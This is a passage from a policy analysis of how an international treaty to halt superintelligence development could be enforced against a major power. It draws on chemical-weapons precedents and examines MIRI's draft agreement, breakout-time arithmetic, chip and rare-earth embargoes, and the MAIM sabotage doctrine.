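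The Council promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement. Unlike snapback, imposing them required a new vote. In February 2017, Western countries proposed sanctions over the chlorine attacks, but Russia and China vetoed them.

The OPCW's members could authorise it to identify attackers without the Council's approval, because they vote in a conference where nobody has a veto. They did so in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, over Russia's objections. The OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017 and later for one at Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office. This was roughly what Baruch had wanted, a majority that could reach a verdict against a great power's wishes. It also bore out Acheson's objection, because the verdicts came years after the attacks and nobody stepped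 in to enforce them.

Without the Council's permission, the United States fired 59 missiles at a Syrian air base after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France after the one on Douma. Large chemical attacks stopped after the second strikes. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but by then his side was also winning the war and needed such weapons less. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024, which fits Roberts's 2001 observation that compliance seldom returned without a change of regime.

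The inspectors achieved the most in North Korea from 1994 to 2002, in Iran from 2016 to 2018 and in Syria in 2013 and 2014. In each period the government had accepted them in return for something it wanted, and the major powers supported the arrangement or at least did not obstruct it. When that support ended, the inspectors could still produce evidence, sometimes very good, but they could no longer destroy a weapon or delay a programme.

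### Russia is accused of using a nerve agent in England

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Someone had put a nerve agent on his front door handle. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after her partner found a perfume bottle that contained more of it. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared.

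The OPCW took its own samples in Salisbury and confirmed in April that the British had identified the chemical correctly. It had no mandate to say who had made or used it. Britain relied on its own police and intelligence services for that, and charged two Russian military intelligence officers in September. Russia denied any involvement.

Britain could have requested a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory but did not. No party had ever requested one. An inspection would probably have failed, because the convention gives the host several days before it must let inspectors inside, and the few grams a poisoner needs can be moved in an afternoon. If inspectors had found nothing, Russia could have claimed innocence. A finished AI model would be about as easy to move as a few grams of poison.

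Russia could veto any penalties in the Security Council, so Britain and its allies imposed their own. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats ten days after the attack. By the end of March more than 20 other countries had expelled well over a hundred more, 60 of them from the United States, and Russia expelled a similar number of diplomats in return. Under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons, the United States restricted exports of sensitive technology to Russia and later barred American banks from some lending to its government. The European Union sanctioned four Russian military intelligence officers.

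The coalition was unusually broad and quick, and it did not need a Security Council vote. But its members chose penalties that did little harm to their own interests. In the same week that Germany expelled four Russian diplomats, its authorities approved construction of a new gas pipeline from Russia. The expulsions must have hurt Russian spying in Europe, and in 2019 Russia agreed to add Novichoks to the convention's list of banned chemicals. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and the OPCW confirmed that his blood contained a nerve agent of the same type.

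## A draft superintelligence treaty, if the United States or China breaks it

Britain and its allies had no agreed procedure for punishing Russia after Salisbury. A draft AI treaty from November 2025 would give every member a legal right to act alone against a violator, by force if necessary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, with numerical limits, deadlines and voting rules, and is detailed enough to work out what would happen if one of the two leading AI powers broke it.

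Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. MIRI does not seem to have revised the agreement's articles since November, and its *Summary* (2026), from May, still describes that version. Scher and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026 and again claimed that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today.

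### What the draft would forbid

Under the draft's main limit, no government could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP of computation or let a company do so. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Many powerful models already exist, and anyone can download some of them, so the draft also limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP.

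These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. They set the ceiling cautiously because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

The draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, but the draft would restrict or ban research into more efficient training methods or better AI chips.

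Any unauthorised training above the limits would count legally as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the government said it was for.

### Who would vote on a violation

An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, which could admit others later. The Council could act only by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions by the agreement's technical staff. No article requires an accused member to abstain.

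A challenge inspection of a Chinese site would therefore need China's vote. China would also have to agree before the Council could find it in violation, call for sanctions against it, order it to give up chips, or disable them remotely. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The AI draft has neither that default nor anything like the snapback of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal.

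A related treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this with a larger council that votes by majority. Its limits and deadlines are nearly the same. It was published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
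| Approving a challenge inspection | Consensus | Majority |
| Finding a violation | Consensus | Majority |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who approves the inspectors | The inspected country and the country that asked | The inspected country and the country that asked |
| Using force | Any party, without a vote beforehand | Any party, without a vote beforehand |

A majority vote would be an improvement, but a major power could still object to the inspectors or refuse them entry. Agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance would help with the first problem. Outvoting China would make its refusal an open violation, which other governments would find harder to excuse, but it wouldn't get the inspectors in. The larger council might also deter the United States or China from joining, as Baruch's voting rules helped to deter the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues expect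 major powers to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, which probably means giving them a veto.

The veto matters less at declared data centres, where the parties would accept continuous monitoring. Inspectors would already be inside, so they would not need a vote to report what they saw. The technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to Washington and Beijing unfiltered, and both governments would keep using their own satellites and spies. The United States could therefore have good evidence against China even if the Council never discussed it.

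### A legal right to attack

Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, the party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or overthrowing a government. It must also publish what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop.

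No country could veto such an action beforehand. Baruch wanted a majority to authorise punishment, whereas this draft lets each country decide for itself, which is closer to what Acheson expected to happen anyway. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards, but it would need consensus to condemn one, so the United States or China could block a verdict against itself.

The parties would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. That promise might restrain bystanders, but it would do little to restrain the country under attack, which would already have broken the agreement's central rule.

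The legal basis is also weaker than the draft suggests. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to that right after an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about when, if ever, a country may strike first. Training a model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. If the violator had signed the agreement, other parties could at least point out that it had accepted the rule in advance.

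### How long a breakout would take

How useful any of these powers would be depends on AI breakout time. Once a government has the chips, the shortest possible time is the length of the training run:

time = C / (N × r)

where C is the computation needed, N is the number of chips and r is the useful computation each chip performs per second. The table assumes, for illustration, that r is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier example of compute accounting. The last column, 500 times the draft's ceiling, is a rough stand-in for a frontier training run.

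| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP (the ceiling) | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 14 days |

In the draft's own table, 100,000 chips reach the ceiling in just under three hours, because that figure assumes a faster, less precise form of arithmetic.

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects a violation notifies the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the complaining country, it can go to the Executive Council, which has no deadline for a decision. If the Council approves a challenge inspection, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Even if the Council decided instantly, inspectors might not enter until the sixth day. By then, a cluster of 100,000 chips that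 started training on the day of the complaint could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the legal maximum.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a developer can cross a threshold without building superintelligence. A model just above 10²⁴ FLOP might be less capable than many that people can already download. After six days, the 145-day run would be only about 4% complete. The draft's deadlines are short enough for a run of that length if the complaint comes early and somebody acts on the answer. They are too long for a run on a million chips, which would complete over 40% of the same training in six days.

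Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, or whether more computation would be enough. Besides the main training run, a developer usually makes many smaller runs first, some of which fail, and then has to train the model further and test it. But a government could save time by starting from a powerful older model. With 100,000 chips, it would pass the draft's 10²³ limit on such further training in about 42 minutes. The table is therefore a rough guide to how quickly a country could break the rules, but a much poorer guide to how quickly it could become dangerous.

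### The same chips become more dangerous

Better algorithms shorten breakout time by reducing C, the computation needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this amount has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that now needs 145 days on 100,000 chips would need 48 days after one year, 16 after two and about five after three. After a little under six years, a developer could reach it without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP.

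Progress isn't always that steady. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that "catch-up" progress, the yearly drop in the computation needed to match an earlier model's capabilities, might be 60-fold. At that rate, the 500-fold gap between the frontier run in the table and the ceiling would disappear in about 18 months. The higher figure is less relevant to a capability nobody has reached yet, but it would matter a great deal to a country trying to match a rival's existing model.

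The research ban is meant to stop this, but it is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but it is harder to detect a few people working on algorithms with ordinary computers. If algorithms improved anyway, the technical staff could lower the FLOP limits, and the head of the staff could lower them immediately for 30 days. Lower limits would help against companies that obey the law, but would not slow a government that was already ignoring the old ones.

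Scher and colleagues also judged, in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much by themselves. Models have improved a lot since then. In a talk that month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warned that if AI systems came to do most AI research, inspectors would have to check how everyone was using existing models, which is much harder than looking for large training runs. A government could then make much of its progress in data centres that appeared to be doing permitted work.

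Breakout time may shrink even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between a leading country and one six months behind, assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Companies need the chips to serve customers, but a government could use them for secret research. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused. Two years later it would need less than six, even if neither country had broken the agreement until then.

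A shorter window requires more monitoring, but each country will spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, the required monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, cooperation is no longer sustainable in the model. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

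These dates depend on invented payoffs, so the direction matters more than the exact figures. MIRI's draft could delay them, because it lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The United States and China would both have to agree to the limit, and the one better at making chips might not want to. Gan also assumes that the victim responds by restarting its own AI development, which is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense. Scher and colleagues include no such response, because they think superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it.

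### A secret Chinese project

Suppose the treaty takes effect and part of the Chinese government keeps 10,000 H100-equivalent chips off the register, in a building disguised as an aluminium plant. Sales records might not reveal the chips, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty finding one with fewer than 100.

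The project could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in three days, but a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take it four years. After two years of secret progress in algorithms at the usual rate, an equivalent run would take a little over five months. Even so, a secret violation gives the other parties more time than any other kind, because a project that has to hide must stay small and is therefore slow.

The two governments might waste time on procedure. Suppose American analysts notice that the plant's heat and electricity use look wrong, and the United States complains. China acknowledges the complaint the next day and says on the fifth day that the site is testing industrial equipment. The United States then asks for a challenge inspection. China can vote against it or propose closed technical talks, which the draft also allows, with no time limit. The haggling over biological sites in the 1990s shows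 how long a government can stall by discussing procedure.

If China did let inspectors in, they would have a reasonable chance of proving the violation. During the 24 hours before entry, foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Someone could still smuggle out a copy of the trained model, but 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment would be much harder to move. Having those chips at an undeclared site would break the agreement, whatever they had been used for. Because an inspection could prove the violation, a government with something to hide would have a strong incentive to veto it.

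The United States would then have to decide based on its own intelligence. A whistleblower might help, since the draft requires the parties to offer asylum to informers and their families. But the United States might not want to reveal its sources, as in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. After the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, other governments would also have reason to want more than American assurances. The draft requires credible evidence for a Protective Action but lets each country judge what counts as credible.

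The United States might have something to hide as well. Scher worries that both countries could anticipate the inspections, "siphon a bit off to the side" and set up secret projects with some of their best scientists. Neither would then want to start inspections that might reach its own sites, so the Council's two members could avoid conflict while both were cheating.

### An open American breach

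Suppose the president of the United States announces that the treaty no longer serves American security, sends the Chinese inspectors home and orders a company to train the largest model it can. The government gives no notice of withdrawal. The chips the company needs are already in working data centres, because the draft leaves large data centres where they are and lets them keep running older models.

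No one needs an inspection to prove this violation, but the training run could be finished quickly. The United States would finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days with 100,000 chips, or in about two weeks with a million. The draft might slow it down a little, because the technical staff can restrict the connections between chips to hinder joint training. Engineers would first have to undo those restrictions, which could take some time, but a government in control of the building could do it.

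The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants planned for seizures by spreading atomic plants among countries. MIRI's draft does not try to equalise chips between countries, so the country with more chips when the treaty begins could also seize more.

If China complained, the United States could ignore it. The Executive Council could do nothing without an American vote. Other members could impose their own sanctions, but many of their companies would hesitate to give up the American market, as European companies did after the United States left the Iran deal. The draft would also allow China to attack the American data centres, and says that such an attack would not be a provocation. It is hard to imagine an American president accepting that. The next section discusses whether China would dare to attack.

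China could also resume training, though the draft does not mention this response. If Finke is right, China would start about seven months behind. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That choice would be more urgent after an open breach, because leaders would know the rival's project existed.

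A smaller open breach might be harder to handle. The United States could announce a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for medical research, which would be clearly illegal without an exemption but would probably produce a model no more dangerous than existing ones. Few governments would start a trade war over it, let alone a war. If they let it pass, the next run could be five times as large. The Treaty of Versailles eroded in a similar way. The draft sets its legal limit well below the point of obvious danger, so other countries would be warned early, when they had the least reason to act.

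### A lawful withdrawal

Article XV contains an exit clause like the NPT's, but with 12 months' notice instead of three. Unlike Japan when it left the naval treaties, a country that left this one would not be free to build what the treaty had banned.

During the notice period, the departing country must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. Under supervision, it must either destroy all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or send them abroad to a place the Executive Council approves. The draft defines advanced chips broadly enough to include many that have nothing to do with AI, such as those in phones. Other parties may still take Protective Actions against the country after it has left.

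Scher and colleagues admit these conditions go beyond the usual precedents. They want to avoid a repeat of North Korea's exit from the NPT. If a country did hand over its chips, the plan would work very well, because the country would have to rebuild an industry before it could train anything large.

But a major power that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up the means to build it. Lawful withdrawal would also deprive it of its existing AI services and much of its chip industry, so even a government that merely thought the treaty unfair would find it very hard to withdraw lawfully. This is the kind of trap that Finke warns against. Under this draft, a country would lose less by openly breaching the treaty than by withdrawing lawfully, and it could do so much faster.

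More likely, the United States or China would give notice and then fail to remove the chips. The notice period could still be useful, because twelve months is about two and a half times as long as the 145-day run, and inspectors could see within weeks whether the first shipments had left. However, the draft sets no timetable for removal within the year, so a government could promise to send everything in the last month. Requiring a quarter of the chips to leave every three months, for example, would expose a false withdrawal within three months. This would improve the warning, but it would not settle how to respond.

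### Why the drafters think their threat would work

Scher and colleagues say that many agreements leave the use of force unstated, but they give two reasons for spelling it out. They think a potential violator will be more strongly deterred if it knows exactly what it risks. Writing down the right to use force also lets them restrict it, with rules against occupation and a requirement to explain each attack.

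Both reasons have some merit. A country that had accepted the rule in advance could not claim surprise, and a clear line might prevent a war over a misunderstanding. But Article XII mainly gives other countries permission, and their doubts about attacking the United States or China have little to do with permission. Stresa's governments also had a legal right to enforce Versailles, and they did not enforce it. The clause might raise q, the probability of a response in the earlier deterrence model, if legal objections were the main obstacle, but the fear of nuclear retaliation would remain.

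As precedents for Protective Actions, the draft cites the Stuxnet worm, the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. In his talk, Scher described a similar escalation, from closer monitoring through sanctions to destroying infrastructure, and took his examples from Iran and North Korea. These cases show that countries sometimes use force to stop a dangerous programme, but none of the targets was a major power.

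The drafters' better argument is that if superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a country that stopped it would be protecting itself, whether or not it cared about the treaty itself. Scher calls the technology self-destructive, since a system its makers can't control would kill them too. Abecassis compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

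This answers part of Iklé's question. In the earlier example, a country did nothing because imposing sanctions would hurt it more than tolerating the violation. If its leaders thought the violation had even a 10% chance of killing everyone, tolerating it would be far worse than imposing sanctions, and the threat of sanctions would become believable. Koch and colleagues found that enforcers often lost because the violator cared more, but here the enforcer might care just as much.

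Fear of superintelligence holds the coalition together only while both governments share it, and a violator presumably no longer would. A government that still believed superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have little reason to build it, so a serious breach by the United States or China would suggest that its leaders now thought they could control it, or that their rival was about to build it first. The other side would have to be sure enough of the danger to risk a nuclear war over it, but its leaders might also wonder whether the violator was right and they were falling behind.

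The draft could be strengthened most by giving other countries more time to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues consider a version in which governments would shut down the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, instead of days or months. That might give even a reluctant coalition time to negotiate, impose sanctions that take years to work, or wait for a change of government, none of which is possible in two weeks.

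They decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of AI that it already uses, and because they think monitoring can work while the chips remain. The choice is defensible against a company or a weak state, because other countries could stop either one quickly once they noticed. Against a major power, it depends heavily on the threat of force, since monitoring would only confirm that the run had begun. They mention some ways with smaller drawbacks to make a breach or withdrawal harder, such as letting the United States and China permanently switch off each other's chips or placing important data centres in third countries, but left them out of the text to keep its deterrence methods minimal.

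## Embargo, sabotage and military strikes against a major power

Few governments would bomb an American or Chinese data centre before trying something less dangerous. Under MIRI's draft, members are expected to try sanctions before sabotage or strikes, and the obvious sanction against an AI project is to stop supplying it with chips. An embargo probably wouldn't start a war, but it takes effect slowly. Sabotage or a missile strike could interrupt a training run at once, but with a greater risk of retaliation.

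### Cutting off the chips

No country can make the best AI chips alone. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those designs, mostly at home, but has begun making some in Arizona. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory the chips need, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals and tools.

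If China broke an AI treaty, the United States and its partners could cut off nearly all of these supplies. They already block some of them. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government withheld the licence in 2019 under American pressure. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips for Huawei on older machines that need several passes to print each fine layer, which is slower and ruins more chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government hoped it would by 2028.

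In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. But a country doesn't need to match Nvidia to break a treaty. Even if each chip did half as much work as a chip in the previous section's table, 200,000 of them could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days.

An embargo also leaves a violator with all the chips it has already installed. With 100,000 of the faster chips and no new ones, it would need the same 145 days for that run. Without an embargo, if it doubled its stock every six months, as Gan's model assumes, it would finish in about 115 days. A complete embargo from the first day would therefore delay it by only about a month. A run ten times larger would take about 16 months without the embargo and four years with it. An embargo is therefore much more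 useful if superintelligence needs far more computing than the violator has when it breaks the treaty.

### What chip and rare-earth controls have achieved

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Nvidia responded by making the H800 for China, with connections between chips slowed just enough to meet the rules. The United States banned its sale to China a year later, but by then the Chinese company DeepSeek already had the roughly 2,000 it used to train V3, a model well above MIRI's proposed ceiling. Chinese companies have also smuggled in chips and rented others abroad.

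The controls still seem to have hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. But the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and reduced American firms' sales. When the US government restricted exports to China of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion.

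China showed that month how it could respond to economic pressure. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and many machines. After Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. Washington cut off China's supply of American chip-design software, then restored it in July after the two governments reached a truce. Washington also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to the magnet deal.

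In October 2025 China extended the controls to more metals and to foreign products that contained even small amounts of them, with special scrutiny for materials used in advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi met in South Korea, and China suspended the new rules for a year. The United States in turn suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies.

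In about three months, China won concessions on technology controls from the United States, which had called those controls vital to its security. China could presumably do the same to a coalition punishing it for breaking an AI treaty, which in Iklé's terms would be discouraging the reaction. American leaders might hold out longer if they thought giving in would lead to superintelligence, but voters would still notice factories closing.

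Neither country can rely on this kind of pressure forever, because an embargo gives its target a reason to find other suppliers. The Pentagon bought a stake in the owner of a Californian rare-earth mine in July 2025, and Beijing has spent heavily on its own chip industry. New mines, refineries and chip factories take years to build, so the leverage should last for a while. But a coalition that uses it in trade disputes may have less of it when someone breaks a treaty.

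### If the United States is the violator

The United States depends on foreign suppliers for almost every step after chip design. In theory, this gives five countries considerable power over an American AI project.

| Country | What it could withhold | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | New AI chips from TSMC | It relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, against China |
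| Netherlands | EUV machines, spare parts and repairs | ASML makes a key part of the machines in California, and the country relies on NATO |
| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | American troops help defend it against North Korea |
| Japan | Chip chemicals and manufacturing equipment | American troops help defend it against China and North Korea |
| China | Rare earths, magnets and metals such as gallium | It would lose American customers and technology |

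Of the five, only China doesn't depend on the United States for its defence, but its exports matter least to a data centre that is already running. Taiwan has the most leverage but is probably the least free to use it, because its government would have to be very frightened of an American AI project before it risked losing American protection.

A Dutch dispute with China in 2025 suggests how a major power might retaliate against a smaller country. In September the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars, because it feared that the owner was moving the business to China. Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began running short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China applied this pressure by withholding cheap, little-known parts, and an American president could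 threaten the Netherlands with much worse.

Washington could also withhold access to American AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, says American officials now use export controls to decide which models companies may release and to whom. He thinks this amounts to a kill switch, and that other countries will hesitate to rely on models they might suddenly lose. A government whose hospitals and banks depended on American models would have another reason to leave a violation unpunished.

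American companies depend on China's models too. According to MacCarthy, Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. China could stop supplying new models, but as with chips, this would not take away what it had already provided, because companies can keep running open models they have downloaded.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

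Sabotage would affect the chips a violator already has. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think major powers would resort to sabotage even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a major power would disable a rival's AI project before the rival could use it to gain permanent dominance. If every government expects this, none should attempt such a project. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

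The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, however, the saboteur acts before the project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM depends on preemption and doesn't need retaliation. Deterrence theorists call this denial, meaning that the violator expects its attempt to fail, whereas punishment leaves the violator worse off even if the attempt succeeds. Denial has an important advantage over sanctions here because it might stop the violator from finishing the model.

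Hendrycks and colleagues propose escalating responses, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. For this to deter anyone, each side must be able to see what the other is building and disable it. Each side also needs a reasonably clear idea of what would provoke an attack, and some confidence that an attack won't start a war.

### Whether rivals could see the project

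Hendrycks and Khoja think this condition is mostly met. Frontier data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, and security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable government to steal their secrets. Intelligence agencies also don't need to be persuaded to spy on rivals, because that is already their job.

A rival government can spot a data centre more easily than it can tell how dangerous the model inside is. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that developers might hide a data centre or spread the work over several. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers themselves often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training run. A foreign spy would have to judge a model's abilities from stolen documents and overheard conversations.

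Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit inspectors. MIRI calls this circular, since a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspectors to see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't show the threat would work. A treaty that put inspectors in declared data centres would help more.

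### Whether sabotage would do enough damage

The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of cyber sabotage that physically destroyed equipment, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced its losses and had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by the time of the 2015 deal. Iran also learned to retaliate, and the United States later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on American banks that began in 2011.

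Losing 11% of the chips would delay a training run only slightly. If a violator with 100,000 chips lost 11,000 on the first day, its 145-day run would take 163 days. Corrupting the model during training might delay it more, but developers save copies as they go and could restart from an earlier one. MIRI also notes that in tabletop exercises American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. These exercises are a small sample, and nobody knows how well real attacks would work.

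Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about delays. They argue that protecting a project against all these attacks would take money and time away from research, and that a government that did so would reveal its intentions. Other countries could then consider "sober next steps". But they don't say what those steps are, even though a major power that has ignored every warning is the hardest case for any treaty.

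Sabotage that only delays an AI project is a better deterrent in a race than under a treaty. In a race, a delay might deter a country that expects its rival to catch up in the meantime. If Finke is right that American models are about seven months ahead, Chinese sabotage that delayed an American project by eight months could wipe out the lead, but only if China were training its own models as fast as it could. Under a treaty, China would have stopped training. The delay would give it time to negotiate or to restart its own programme, but the American project would still be ahead.

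An easier form of disruption doesn't require destroying anything. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* suggests that China might secretly tamper with an American model during training, or just claim that it had. American commanders might then be afraid to use the model for anything important. The claim alone could be quite effective, because the developers would have trouble disproving it.

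### What would provoke an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They think this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. MIRI doubts this, since some researchers think it could take only days or weeks. Governments may also struggle to tell when the line has been crossed, because companies automate research gradually and each step looks much like the last.

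The defenders reply that a vague threat can still deter. They point out that American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and that nobody has tried to take down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots flying near NATO countries, who don't know exactly what would get them shot down but would probably behave worse if they were sure nothing would.

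These examples show that governments can deter obvious attacks without defining every case. They are less helpful for gradual research, where a government may not realise that its rival sees anything unusual. A FLOP ceiling would set a clearer and earlier line. MIRI prefers this kind of limit for the same reason, and suggests that governments could watch chip factories or large concentrations of computing. But an early line may be too far from any real danger to justify an attack, as with the small American breach in the previous section.

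### Whether the attack would stay limited

A government that can threaten sabotage could also deter it by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which they read as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before attacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague warnings deter, but if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter attacks on data centres.

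They think gradual escalation would reduce the danger. A cyberattack that did limited damage would show that a government was serious and give its rival a chance to negotiate before anyone used missiles. They also argue that a bid for total dominance through AI is itself close to an act of war, so sabotage would be self-defence. They say that norms can change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

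*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) gives one of the first detailed critiques of the plan. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects each side to watch the other's AI work with near paranoia, never sure when the moment of danger has come. He also notes that a country might win the race before its rival attacked, and then be able to block the attack. Both sides would therefore have reason to move early, the leader by racing in secret and the follower by attacking on thin evidence.

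*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a regime would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage the other. Better cyber defences could upset this balance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be far more dangerous.

Mazarr would rather make AI systems harder to attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to strike each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and protect their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes an AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Both plans might well make a war over AI less likely. They would also make an AI treaty much harder to enforce by sabotage, because the same measures would protect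 a violator's data centres.

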